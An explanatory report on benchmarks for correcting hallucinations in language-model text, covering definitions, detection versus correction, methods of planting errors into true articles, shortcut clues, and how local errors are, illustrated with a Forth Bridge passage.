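# Benchmarks for Hallucination Correction in Language Models

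## What hallucination correction is and how it is tested

Hallucination correction is the repair of false or unsupported statements in text written by a language model. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce similar text, and its false statements read as smoothly as its true ones. A corrector, usually also a language model, receives the finished text and tries to fix the false or unsupported statements without changing anything else. Researchers compare correctors using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test texts with an agreed scoring method.

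Most of the benchmarks described here start with a correct text, the *original*. Their builders change a word, a name or a date in it to make the *corrupted text*, give that to a model, and check whether the text it returns, the *corrected text*, matches the original. A short passage about a Scottish bridge is the example throughout.

> Original: The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. It carries the railway across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh, and was designed by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker.

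> Corrupted: The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. It carries the road across the Firth of Forth, west of Aberdeen, and was designed by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker.

"Road" is a *word-level error*, an ordinary word that is wrong and changes the sentence's meaning. "Aberdeen" is an *entity-level error*, a wrong name, place, date, number or technical term that can be corrected by replacing it. Both errors are grammatical, and they aren't absurd, because a separate road bridge has stood about a kilometre to the west since 1964 and Aberdeen is a real Scottish city, though some 150 km to the north-east.

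A perfect answer changes "road" back to "railway" and "Aberdeen" back to "Edinburgh", and leaves the other 27 words unchanged. An answer that also wrote "Sir John Fowler" would be true but worse. If the model had received the original, error-free passage, a perfect answer would have returned it unchanged.

### Faithfulness and factuality

In this report, a *hallucination* is a statement in a model's text that is false or unsupported by the source the text should follow. A false statement fails the standard of *factuality*, which is agreement with the facts of the world, while an unsupported statement fails the standard of *faithfulness*, which is agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is true.

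A text can be faithful to its source without being factual, or factual without being faithful. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user then asks where Holmes lives. The answer "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage but not factual, since Holmes never existed. The answer "Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address" is factual but contradicts the passage. Researchers who work on summaries might call the second answer a hallucination, while those who work on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify its reference world and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

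The same split appears in ordinary news summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes an article reporting that Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London. A machine-written summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never gives the year. The paper classes this as an *extrinsic* hallucination, one that adds material the document lacks. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material the document does contain, as when another summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, but their annotators found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

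True additions matter much more when the reference is only a few words long. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two standards as rules for marking an answer against a reference. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it is hallucinated if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific claims (a date, a name, a number) is false. The rules can therefore differ on a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if the question is when the Forth Bridge opened and the reference answer is "4 March 1890", an answer that gives that date and correctly names the designers fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual one.

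The choice of rule can greatly change the results. Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator mark 900 answers for factual correctness, then gave the same answers to automated judges. The annotator marked 147 answers from one small model as correct, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of them when given a faithfulness-style instruction. With an instruction about factual correctness, the same judge flagged only 40 of those answers, but it missed 17 real errors in the model's other answers, where it had missed none before.

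*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. This distinction helps explain why a model errs, but it is less useful for correction, because a reader of the corrupted passage needs "railway" whatever the training data contained. The original bridge passage is true, so restoring it is both faithful to the source and factually correct. If the original had given the wrong opening date, restoring it would have been faithful but factually wrong.

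### Detecting, localising and correcting

The word "correction" covers three tasks. *Detection* is deciding whether a text contains an error. *Localisation* is identifying the exact words that are wrong, here "road" and "Aberdeen". Identifying only the sentence that contains an error is partial localisation. *Correction* is replacing the wrong words with the right ones.

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) tests detection, localisation and correction separately. It uses 1,001 answers from a science forum on Reddit, which the researchers corrupted by negating a statement or swapping a term, for example "your DNA" for "your RNA". In the detection task, the model judges whether an answer is sound. In the localisation task, it marks the wrong stretch of text, and the mark counts if it overlaps enough with the actual error. In the correction task, the researchers mark the wrong term, and the model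 only has to supply the right one.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged 67% of answers correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. It located 47% of the swapped terms and restored 28%. Even when it already had the error's location, it could not produce the missing term in most cases. These scores are old, and the percentages are not strictly comparable because an exact match is a stricter test than a yes-or-no judgment. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, located 69% of the negated statements but only 13% of the swapped terms, so a model can do well on one task and poorly on another.

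When a benchmark tests only the full correction task, the cause of a failure is harder to identify. A model that leaves "road" unchanged may not have noticed the error, or may have noticed it but not known the correct replacement. One remedy is to collect the intermediate steps. *HAD* (2025) instructs a single model to report whether there is a hallucination, which words are hallucinated, and what the correct version is.

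Some errors have no correction in this sense. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, sort the errors in model answers by type. A wrong birth date or verb can be replaced with the right one, but their examples also include the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi is known for "his famous airplane kick". No such kick exists, so the editor has no correct name to substitute and can only delete the claim. A benchmark built by swapping words contains errors that can be repaired by restoring the original words.

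### Correcting the text or changing the model

Everything so far concerns *post-editing*, the correction of a text after a model has finished it. *Knowledge editing* instead tries to correct the model itself, usually by altering some of its weights, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the target as a triplet such as "Rome", "is located in", "Italy". The edit should change one such fact, hold when a user rephrases the question, and leave everything else unchanged.

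*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of editing a model to name Jakub Pachocki instead of Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. The edited model should also correctly answer questions that depend on the change, such as the chief scientist's country of birth, and should still name the same chief executive as before. One fine-tuning method scored nearly 100% on older test sets for such edits. On questions that the models had been shown to answer wrongly before editing, it scored around 60% for two of the three models tested. The older sets did not check whether the model's original answers were wrong. On one of them, Llama2-7B answered 47% of the questions correctly before any edit.

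Post-editing has a narrower effect, since replacing "road" with "railway" fixes this passage but doesn't prevent the model from making the same error in the next one. A missed error also doesn't show that the model's stored knowledge is wrong. A model may correctly answer that the Forth Bridge carries trains and still miss the word "road" when it proofreads a page, so a correction benchmark tests reading and editing as well as knowledge.

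### From grammar to facts

The oldest related task is grammatical error correction. Its annotators mostly make the smallest changes that give an error-free text "with the same perceived meaning", according to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2022). For example, "I sat in the talk" becomes "I sat in on the talk". *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) set a task in which the meaning has to change because the original claim is factually wrong. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applied post-editing to machine-written news summaries. In one summary, its corrector used the news article to change "France's memorial day" to "Israel's". *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) extended correction to the answers of general language models. It searched the web for evidence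 after an answer was generated, then revised the answer to match. Recent systems such as *FactCorrector* (2026) do this for long answers, one claim at a time.

Correcting a sentence's grammar or spelling does not necessarily correct its facts. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an existing Chinese spelling dataset, in which a sentence called the US Constitution an example of a flexible "line law". The dataset's official correction fixes the mistyped character, giving "flexible constitution", but the claim is still misleading because the US Constitution is commonly regarded as rigid. The corrupted bridge passage, by contrast, has no grammatical errors, so a grammar corrector would be right to return it unchanged.

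Thorne and Vlachos define correction as a task in which a system takes a claim *c* and the evidence *E(c)* it has retrieved for that claim, and produces a new claim *c′*. The new claim must be intelligible without further context, be supported by the retrieved evidence, and address the error in *c*. The last condition matters most, because a system can meet the other two without correcting the error. Given the claim "France is in South America", it could write "France is a republic", which is readable and easy to support with evidence, but the correction Thorne and Vlachos want is "France is in Europe". Similarly, an editor could keep "road" in the bridge passage and rewrite everything around it to describe the road bridge of 1964, which would make the text true but about the wrong bridge.

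This loophole is larger for longer texts. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could achieve perfect support by replacing the answer with the retrieved document, so they score *preservation* separately, as the degree to which a revision keeps the intent and wording of the original text. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement for single claims, so the content of a claim that is already correct should not change. Counting only corrections can make an editor look better than it is. In one evaluation, *FactCorrector* corrected 67.4% of the wrong atomic claims (short statements of one fact each) in a set of answers but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones.

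### Why benchmarks use planted errors

Grading a correction requires knowing what was wrong and what should have been there. People can establish this for errors that models make on their own, but slowly. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, annotators needed about ten minutes per answer. Two of them worked on each one, and their agreement on the exact type of error was only 60.3%.

Mistakes in published writing are no easier to collect. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on four million characters of Chinese text and checked the results by hand. They found about four confirmed errors per 10,000 characters in professional texts, which had already been edited. They found more than three times as many in online forums, but the prose was informal and lacked authoritative references to establish what was correct. They therefore inserted errors into clean professional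 texts.

This is *error injection*, and the original text serves as the answer key. The builder has a record of where each planted error is, which words are wrong and which words belong there, so no one has to research the facts to grade a correction. The original is also used to check preservation, because a corrector should leave every word outside the planted errors unchanged, and to grade clean controls, which are texts with no errors. Cao and colleagues tested their corrector on 5,780 corrupted summaries and 5,710 clean ones, and counted a repair as successful only if the result matched the original exactly.

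Exact match is a strict standard, and sometimes an unfair one. In grammar, as Bryant and colleagues note, "I like kissing you" and "I like to kiss you" are equally good corrections of "I like kiss you", and a test set that lists only one of them underrates a system that chooses the other. Factual corrections can vary in the same way. A model might correct the bridge passage with "It carries trains across the Firth of Forth", which is true and brief but differs from the original. "Aberdeen" has fewer plausible corrections, since "Edinburgh" is the obvious replacement. Corrections of swapped names, dates and numbers are therefore the easiest to score automatically.

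## How errors are put into real articles

Since 2020, the tools for planting errors have changed more than the steps. A benchmark builder chooses a text, picks a few words, replaces them with something false, records the change and checks the result. A mistake at any step can end up in the answer key and lower the score of a model that responded correctly.

### The steps in order

The original article has to be true, because the benchmark penalises any departure from it. Most builders start from Wikipedia or edited news. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HALUCHECK, a current benchmark in English and Chinese. Its text part draws on Wikipedia passages and datasets of factual questions, and it treats the passages, the correct answers and their supporting evidence as free of errors. Checking every statement in thousands of articles would require the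 labour that injecting errors is meant to save, so builders accept any mistakes in the source.

Next, the builder needs a sentence that states a checkable fact. "The bridge is one of Scotland's best-loved sights" is unsuitable because changing a word would produce a different opinion rather than a clear error. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) started with Wikipedia biographies of 500 people in English, Arabic and Turkish. They dropped pages with fewer than 20 sentences and had OpenAI's GPT-4 copy five factual sentences from each remaining page.

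Within the sentence, the builder picks a *span*, the exact run of words to replace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, treat a name such as "San Diego" as one unit, because replacing half of it would produce a name that nobody uses. They also leave punctuation and function words unchanged in their dataset, HADES. To choose their targets, Qiu and colleagues studied model-written text that the FActScore project had already split into atomic claims. They found high error rates for claims containing names, and especially for those containing numbers and dates. They therefore made HALUCHECK's errors by moving a fact from one person or place to another, changing a number, or adding an invented detail.

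A good replacement is the same kind of thing as the original and fairly close to it. In the bridge passage, "Aberdeen" works, but "Lisbon" would stand out. HALUCHECK grades its replacements as obvious, moderate or subtle, so that a builder can see how close to the truth an error must be before a model misses it. *HAD* sets narrower rules for errors of factual recall. Each error may affect only one atomic fact and may not introduce an invented person, thing or event. HALUCHECK allows invented details, but excluding them is safer for a correction benchmark, because an invention such as Messi's "airplane kick" has no correct version to restore.

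Later mentions of a changed fact can reveal the error. Suppose the bridge passage continued with "Its two railway tracks are still in use." A model could then find the planted "road" by comparing the two sentences, without knowing anything about the bridge. A builder who wants to test knowledge has to change the tracks into lanes too and record that change, but should leave the contradiction in if the aim is to test careful reading. HADES contains such contradictions and lists them as separate types. In one passage, a man who raced bicycles from 1985 to 1987 "was born in April, 1992", where the original has "died". HalluVerse25 avoids the problem by using single sentences.

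For the bridge passage, the record would show that word 12 is "road" and should be "railway", and that word 20 is "Aberdeen" and should be "Edinburgh". The record is reliable only if nothing else in the text changed. That is easy to guarantee when a program swaps the words and much harder when a language model rewrites the sentence.

The last step is to check that the new text is false, fluent and different in meaning from the original. "It carries the rail line across the Firth of Forth" fails because it is a paraphrase. "West of Leith" fails because Leith is Edinburgh's port, so the altered sentence is still true. In HalluVerse25, two native speakers of each language compared every original with its edited version and gave the pair a zero if the edit was ungrammatical or contained no error. If GPT-4 delivered its five sentences for every page, 1,310 of 1,620 English sentences were kept,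 about 81%, compared with 77% for Arabic and 75% for Turkish. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edits were therefore unusable, even with a capable model writing them.

HALUCHECK is too large for people to read in full, so several models score each corrupted sample. Qiu and colleagues keep only the samples that get high scores from more than one model. They then test fluency by measuring *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and add a manual check.

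The choice of injector, the program or model that writes the wrong words, largely determines what these checks have to catch.

| Injector | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A correct text and the names, numbers, dates and pronouns in it | The text with one item swapped for another of its type | A narrow range of errors, and swaps that do not fit the sentence |
| Masked language model | A correct text with some words blanked out | The text with the blanks refilled | A replacement that is still true |
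| Trained corruptor | A correct claim with blanks, plus evidence | A claim that should be false | The original claim again, or an unrelated one |
| Prompted language model | A correct text, a definition of an error type and some examples | The text with a tagged error | Untagged changes, and errors too absurd to fool anyone |

### Swapping by rule

Rules are the oldest of the four methods. Cao and colleagues used them in 2020 to train their corrector for news summaries. A program found the names, numbers and dates in summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and a rule swapped one of them for a random item of the same type from the article. Another rule replaced a pronoun with a different one of the same grammatical case. In one example, a rule changed the number of passengers and crew who fell ill on a cruise ship from 100 to 95. In the article, 95 is the number of sick passengers alone,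 so a corrector can't find the error merely by checking for numbers that aren't in the article.

The researchers corrupted 30% of 287,227 training summaries to match the error rate an earlier study found in machine-written summaries. The trained corrector exactly restored 62.1% of the corrupted summaries in the artificial test set. They then ran it on 503 summaries produced by real systems, 62 of which contradicted or misrepresented their article. It changed 19 of these and repaired 11 of the 62 (17.7%).

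A sample of 62 is small, but the drop is too large for that to explain. A stricter standard doesn't explain it either, because people judged the real repairs by reading them, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. The corrector also intervened less often on real text, altering 26.3% of the clean summaries in the artificial set but only 39 of the 441 consistent real ones (8.8%). Five of those 39 edits changed the meaning. The corrector had learned to spot swapped items, and many real errors are of another kind.

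In one of the corrector's failures, a system had written that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition", when the article gave 147 as the number of dead and 19 as the number in critical condition. The corrector replaced 147 with 19 and produced "19 people, including 142 students". The phrase about students also had to be deleted, but none of the rules had ever inserted a phrase that needed deleting. Cao and colleagues had picked their four error types after reading 100 machine-written summaries, so the types were common, but they still concluded that the artificial errors did not represent the variety of real ones.

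Benchmark builders still use rules to insert errors when they want tight control over the kind of error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts the mistakes that newspapers admit to in published corrections, then imitates them by replacing words. Published corrections are too few for a large test set, so the rules are used to generate more errors of the same kinds.

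### Refilling blanks

A rule can only insert words that someone has listed or that the source contains, whereas a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words from the words on both sides, can propose any word that fits. HADES used a masked language model called BERT to alter the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles through three operations.

1. *Mask.* From the third sentence on, the program blanks out randomly chosen words or whole names. The first two sentences stay intact as context.
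2. *Replace.* BERT fills the blanks from left to right. The program removes the original word from BERT's list of candidates, so that it can't come back, and samples from the ten most likely words that remain.
3. *Rank.* The program makes 20 corrupted versions of each passage and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under a second model, GPT-2. Each replacement may suit its own sentence while the passage as a whole has stopped making sense, and this step is meant to remove such passages.

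The result was about a million corrupted passages, though any given change might not be an error. BERT had learned much of Wikipedia's content and often supplied a word that was just as true. In a passage on wartime Germany, it harmlessly changed labourers "working in" factories to labourers "employed by" them, but it also introduced an error by changing a plan to "disarm" the SS into a plan "to directly attack" it.

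Liu and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to compare each replacement with the original. Four workers judged every case, with up to two more if the first four disagreed. The workers reached a consensus on 10,954 of the 12,719 cases, and these went into the dataset. In the early rounds, about 90% of the replacements were errors. To balance errors and non-errors, the researchers retrained a detector after each round and used it to select less obvious cases for the next. They also discarded replacements whose meaning was too close to the original, which they measured by comparing another language model's internal representations of the two phrases.

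In the final dataset, more than 90% of the replaced names, dates and other entities were errors, but about two-thirds of the replaced verbs were not. Verbs such as "make" and "create" are often interchangeable, whereas names such as "Edinburgh" and "Aberdeen" are not. The synonym check therefore matters far more for a benchmark with word-level errors than for one that only swaps names.

A correction benchmark should not copy the HADES filter that removed many cases in which one date or name had replaced another. Liu and colleagues removed these cases because a judge who sees both versions can tell immediately that the fact has changed. A corrector sees only the corrupted version, so a wrong date may be the hardest kind of error to correct.

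### Training a model to corrupt

*Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LIFE, a method that trains a model to write false statements, which BERT is not trained to do. Its three stages are mask, corrupt and correct. The training data came from FEVER, a large collection of short claims based on Wikipedia, some true and some that people had deliberately made false.

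Training starts with a false claim, such as "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC." A program masks the words that don't occur in the evidence, here "ended" and "301". The corruptor receives the masked claim and the evidence, and has to reproduce the false claim. Since the evidence supports a different date, it can succeed only by writing something that the evidence contradicts. After training, it receives true claims with 30% of their words masked at random. Given the correct claim that the war ended in 201 BC, it produced three false versions: that the war began in 201 BC, that it ended in 218 BC (the year it began), and that it ended in 201 AD.

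The corruptor needs different masks in training and in use. When it was trained with evidence-based masks and used with random ones, the final corrector scored 65.6 on SARI, a measure from 0 to 100 that compares the words a correction keeps, deletes and adds with those in a reference answer. With random masks in both stages, the corrector scored 60.0. Random masks often miss the false words in a training claim, so the corruptor learns only to fill gaps that don't affect whether the claim is true. When it is later given a true claim, it tends to return one that is still true.

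It can also write an entirely new claim. LIFE first discards any pair in which nothing has changed, then applies two filters to catch new claims. The first uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It divides this number by the length of the original claim and rejects any result above 0.3. Changing "201" to "218" in the 37-character claim takes two replacements, which gives 0.05, so the claim passes. The second filter is a classifier that sorts claims into supported, refuted and unverifiable. It rejects a claim if the estimated probability of "unverifiable" exceeds 0.2, on the grounds that such a claim is probably off topic.

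Neither filter rejects a changed claim that is still true. A few such claims among thousands of training examples do little harm, and removing both filters lowered the SARI score only from 65.6 to 64.1. In a benchmark, however, each such claim would be a test item with no error to correct.

In *PivotFEC*, the same research group (He, Jin and colleagues, 2023) also argued that injecting errors is easier than correcting them. Their example is the claim "The 2013 NBA draft was held in New York." Moving the draft to Los Angeles, changing the year or inserting "not" would each make it false. Someone who receives the Los Angeles version has to find the error among several possible ones, and then know or look up the one right answer.

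To test the idea, they gave ChatGPT eight worked examples of correction and asked it to correct false claims. They then reversed the same eight examples, had ChatGPT inject errors into true claims, and trained a much smaller model, T5-base, to correct the results. T5-base scored 66.3 on SARI, against 58.4 for ChatGPT correcting directly. Human judges found that T5-base fixed the error in 54.7% of a sample of claims, against 42.0% for ChatGPT.

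This is good evidence that the injected errors were useful, but weaker evidence for the general claim. The small model had trained on thousands of short claims like those in the test, while ChatGPT had seen eight. ChatGPT also tended to copy extra facts from the evidence, which lowers its SARI score even when the error is gone. The argument about the number of possible answers holds regardless of the experiment, and it means that a model can write a benchmark it could not pass itself.

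PivotFEC also compared error injectors. Correctors trained on ChatGPT's errors did best (66.3), followed by those trained on errors from refilled blanks (61.2) and from swapped names (59.7). The rule-based methods needed 10,000 examples to reach their peak, while ChatGPT needed 2,000. PivotFEC attributes this to rule-based claims that were ungrammatical or had drifted off topic.

### Prompting a model to insert errors

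Prompting a language model to insert errors has since become the usual method, following the example of FAVA, an editor that Mishra and colleagues trained on 35,074 synthetic examples. They had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages, each in a random genre such as a blog post, a speech or a text message, without adding information. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors from a list of six types, one type at a time, leaving the earlier errors in place. It tagged each change to show the old words, the new words and the type of error. A program then removed the tags and the old words to produce the corrupted text, and discarded examples with untagged changes.

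Inserting one error type at a time matters because ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. Human judges rated 50 examples from 0 to 2 for validity (whether the errors followed the definitions) and quality (whether they were realistic). The step-by-step method scored 1.66 for validity and 1.36 for quality, while the single-step method scored 1.1 and 0.9. A score of 2 required every error in a passage to meet the standard, and 1 required at least half, so even the better method left a fair number of unrealistic errors. Also, if ChatGPT misstated a fact while rewriting an article as a speech, the misstatement became part of the "correct" text.

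In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) reused the method for 30 languages. They machine-translated FAVA's training data. For the test data, they had GPT-4 write answers to questions and then insert errors into them. Human annotators in five languages marked the errors without knowing where GPT-4 had put them, and rated how likely each was to fool a reader. The annotators rated 40.5% of the errors likely or very likely to fool a reader and 46.5% unlikely or very unlikely.

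Detectors trained on the translated data agreed much better with GPT-4's record than with the human marks. In German, the best detector had an F1 score of 89.5 against the record and 65.0 against the human marks. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that are real. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which contains the same kind of machine-made error. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 also wrote the "correct" answers, so a text may contain unintentional mistakes that it never recorded. Using a human-written original avoids most of that problem.

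HalluVerse25 kept FAVA's tags and its practice of prompting for one error type at a time, and added an instruction to change nothing else. Its prompt for entity errors gives three pairs of original and edited sentences, but two of the originals are already false. In one, Neil Armstrong lands on Mars, and in the other, Marie Curie wins both of her Nobel Prizes in chemistry. The prompt for whole-sentence errors includes an implausible example in which Isaac Newton walks on the moon in 1687. GPT-4 followed that example, and in one published sample a companion of Muhammad wins the Nobel Prize for Physics.

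Errors can be added directly, by editing a finished text, or indirectly, by having a model alter the source document and then summarise the altered version. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods, and its best detectors were trained on indirect errors. However, the indirect method can't supply reference answers for correction, because the corrupted summary has no correct version that differs from it in a few known words. Alfano and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the faithful summaries are faithful or the corrupted ones unfaithful.

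HALUCHECK prompts a model to write the errors, as FAVA does, and its span records and perplexity test follow HADES. Its newer elements are the three levels of difficulty and injectors from several model families.

### Clues that give an error away

A model can sometimes spot an injected error from its wording or length, without knowing the facts. In one of FAVA's training passages, the injector changed the name of a games console from "3DO Interactive Multiplayer" to "3DO Interactive Singleplayer", which looks suspicious even to a reader who has never heard of the console. In HalluVerse25, "the war's tide decisively turned against Japan" became "turned with Japan", which is unnatural English. HalluVerse25's edited sentences are also longer than the originals, by about 7% on average in English and 10% in Turkish. A model that uses these clues gets credit for knowledge or careful reading that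 it may not have.

Inserted errors can leave statistical clues as well as odd words. In HADES, BERT assigned a higher probability, on average, to the replacements that turned out false than to the harmless ones. A simple statistical classifier using only features such as word probability, word frequency and part of speech was right 62% of the time, in a dataset where about 55% of the cases are errors. A fine-tuned BERT model that was given the text reached 72%. A fluency filter doesn't remove this kind of clue and might strengthen it, since it favours predictable wording.

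Builders can test for such shortcuts directly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, trained a classifier on only the length of the title, the number of authors and the year. The classifier beat always guessing the more common label by 4.6 percentage points, just under the 5 points that the benchmark treats as evidence of a shortcut. A test based on these three features can't detect clues in the wording.

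Another test changes the model that plants the errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that Qwen3-32B planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested them on statements from Mistral and Llama models. F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on one of the three tasks and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two. The detectors had evidently learned more than patterns specific to Qwen, but they could still have learned patterns that all three models share, because the instructions for planting errors stayed the same.

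*DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which covers image captions, uses the most thorough filter. One model plants errors in a long caption, and a second model, GPT-5.2, tries to find them without seeing the picture. The first model revises the errors over several rounds, and the ones that remain are those the second model could not identify from the text alone. A reader without the picture can't tell that a caption has called a red car blue, so if the second model finds an error, something in the text must have revealed it.

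The same filter is harder to apply to articles about the real world. If a model flags "road" in the bridge passage, the cause may be the awkward wording or the model's knowledge that the Forth Bridge carries trains. Discarding every flagged error would remove both the clumsy errors and those the model can detect from its knowledge, leaving a test made up of errors that particular model misses.

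## How much of an article a model must read to correct an error

Tests of correction that use swapped words rest on the assumption that many hallucinations are *local*, meaning that a model can notice and repair them within one sentence. A reader can notice a *document-level error* only by comparing distant parts of a text or following its argument. Whether an error is local can depend on whether we consider the words that must change, the text a model must read to notice the error, or the evidence it needs to repair it.

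### One wrong word in the bridge passage

Both errors in the bridge passage can be corrected by changing one word. Anyone who knows where the Firth of Forth is can see from the sentence alone that "Aberdeen" is wrong. The error in "road" is harder to notice because its sentence begins with "It", which on its own could mean the nearby road bridge. A model needs the previous sentence to identify the bridge, and outside knowledge of what that bridge carries.

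A later sentence such as "Trains have used it ever since" would reduce the need for that knowledge, but it wouldn't prove that "road" is wrong, because some bridges carry both road and rail.

An error can also be easier to notice than to correct. "Work began in 1892 and the bridge opened in 1890" is impossible, but nothing in the sentence shows which year is wrong. To correct the error, the model has to know or look up that work began in 1882.

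| Corrupted text | Words to change | Needed to notice the error | Needed to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "west of Aberdeen" | One | The same sentence and some geography | The same geography, or a map |
| "It carries the road" | One | The previous sentence and knowledge of the bridge | The same knowledge, or a source on the bridge |
| "It carries the road", then "Trains have used it ever since" | One | Both sentences | The later sentence, if the bridge carries only one kind of traffic |
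| "Work began in 1892 and the bridge opened in 1890" | One | The same sentence | Knowledge of the bridge, or a source |
| "It carries the road", then "Its four lanes are often full" | One, plus the whole second sentence | The sentence naming the bridge and knowledge of it | The same knowledge, or a source on the bridge |

### How many words have to change

Mishra and colleagues counted the kinds of error that models make without being asked to. Their test set, FavaBench, has 902 passages that ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat, an open model, wrote in answer to questions that require factual knowledge. Annotators read each answer alongside the top ten web search results, marked the wrong words and assigned every error to one of six types.

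| Type | What is wrong | Usual repair | Share of ChatGPT's errors | Share of Llama2-Chat's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A name, date or similar item | Replace a few words | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective | Replace a few words | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Contradictory | A whole statement that the evidence refutes | Remove it | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| Invented | Something that does not exist | Remove it | 4.6% | 23.0% |
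| Subjective | An opinion | Remove it | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Unverifiable | A claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes | Remove it or mark it | 18.7% | 5.1% |

Entity errors (wrong names, dates and the like) and relation errors (wrong verbs and prepositions) together made up 49.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 49.0% of Llama2-Chat's. So about half of the errors were local in the sense of needing a small edit, and nearly all of these were entity errors.

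In their introduction, however, Mishra and colleagues write that types other than entity errors make up over 60% of hallucinations. In their own breakdown, those types make up only 53.1% of all marked errors for ChatGPT and 53.5% for Llama2-Chat, so no weighting of the two models can bring the total above 60%. The paper also reports that 60.8% of ChatGPT's responses and 74.7% of Llama2-Chat's contained at least one hallucination of any type. The "over 60%" may come from confusing the 60.8% of responses with a share of errors, or from an earlier count, so the breakdown by type is safer to use.

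Even "about half" is approximate, because the annotators often disagreed about an error's exact type, both models date from 2023, and an error's type doesn't determine how long the edit must be. For example, one contradictory statement is that Messi "has yet to gain captaincy" of Argentina's national team. The evidence refutes the whole sentence, but an editor could correct it by changing a few words.

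A benchmark of swapped words can't show how often models make short errors, because its builder chose to make the errors short. A high score shows only that a model can repair them. According to FavaBench's figures, such a benchmark would represent about half of the errors and omit the invented, subjective and unverifiable claims that an editor has to delete.

### How much evidence a repair needs

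Correcting one word may require a long search. Mishra and colleagues used FAVA, an editing model they trained, to correct biographies written by Alpaca 13B, a small open model, and varied the documents FAVA received. They scored the corrected biographies with FActScore, which measures the share of atomic claims that Wikipedia supports.

The unedited biographies scored 42.5. Editing them with one retrieved document raised the score to 44.2, and using five raised it to 47.0. Replacing one of the five documents with the introductory paragraph about the person raised it to 50.1. That 3.1-point gain was slightly larger than the 2.8-point gain from going from one document to five.

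These scores cover whole biographies, each with many claims, so they don't show how many documents a model needs to correct a single error. Five documents might help because correcting each error takes several, or because different errors require different documents. The second explanation would fit the bridge passage, where a history of the bridge would correct "road" and a map would correct "Aberdeen".

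Deleting an invented claim can require more evidence than replacing a wrong detail. One page with Messi's date of birth is enough to correct a wrong date, but no single page shows that he never invented an "airplane kick". FAVA was weak at detecting invented and unverifiable claims. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the need to search well beyond the top five documents.

### Errors that lie between sentences

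Some errors lie in how two sentences connect, so a reader can't find them by checking either sentence alone. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators classify the errors in 2,250 machine-written news summaries. The annotators judged one sentence at a time but saw the whole summary, so they could catch errors spanning several sentences.

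Two of FRANK's seven error types concern links between statements. In a *coreference error*, a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. One example summary states that the first Ebola vaccine "was approved in 2019" and continues with "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year". In the source, "they" are scientists, but the summary hasn't mentioned any. In a *discourse link error*, the statements are in the wrong order or have the wrong causal connection. In FRANK's example summary, scientists sequence the virus's DNA after running successful human trials of a vaccine.

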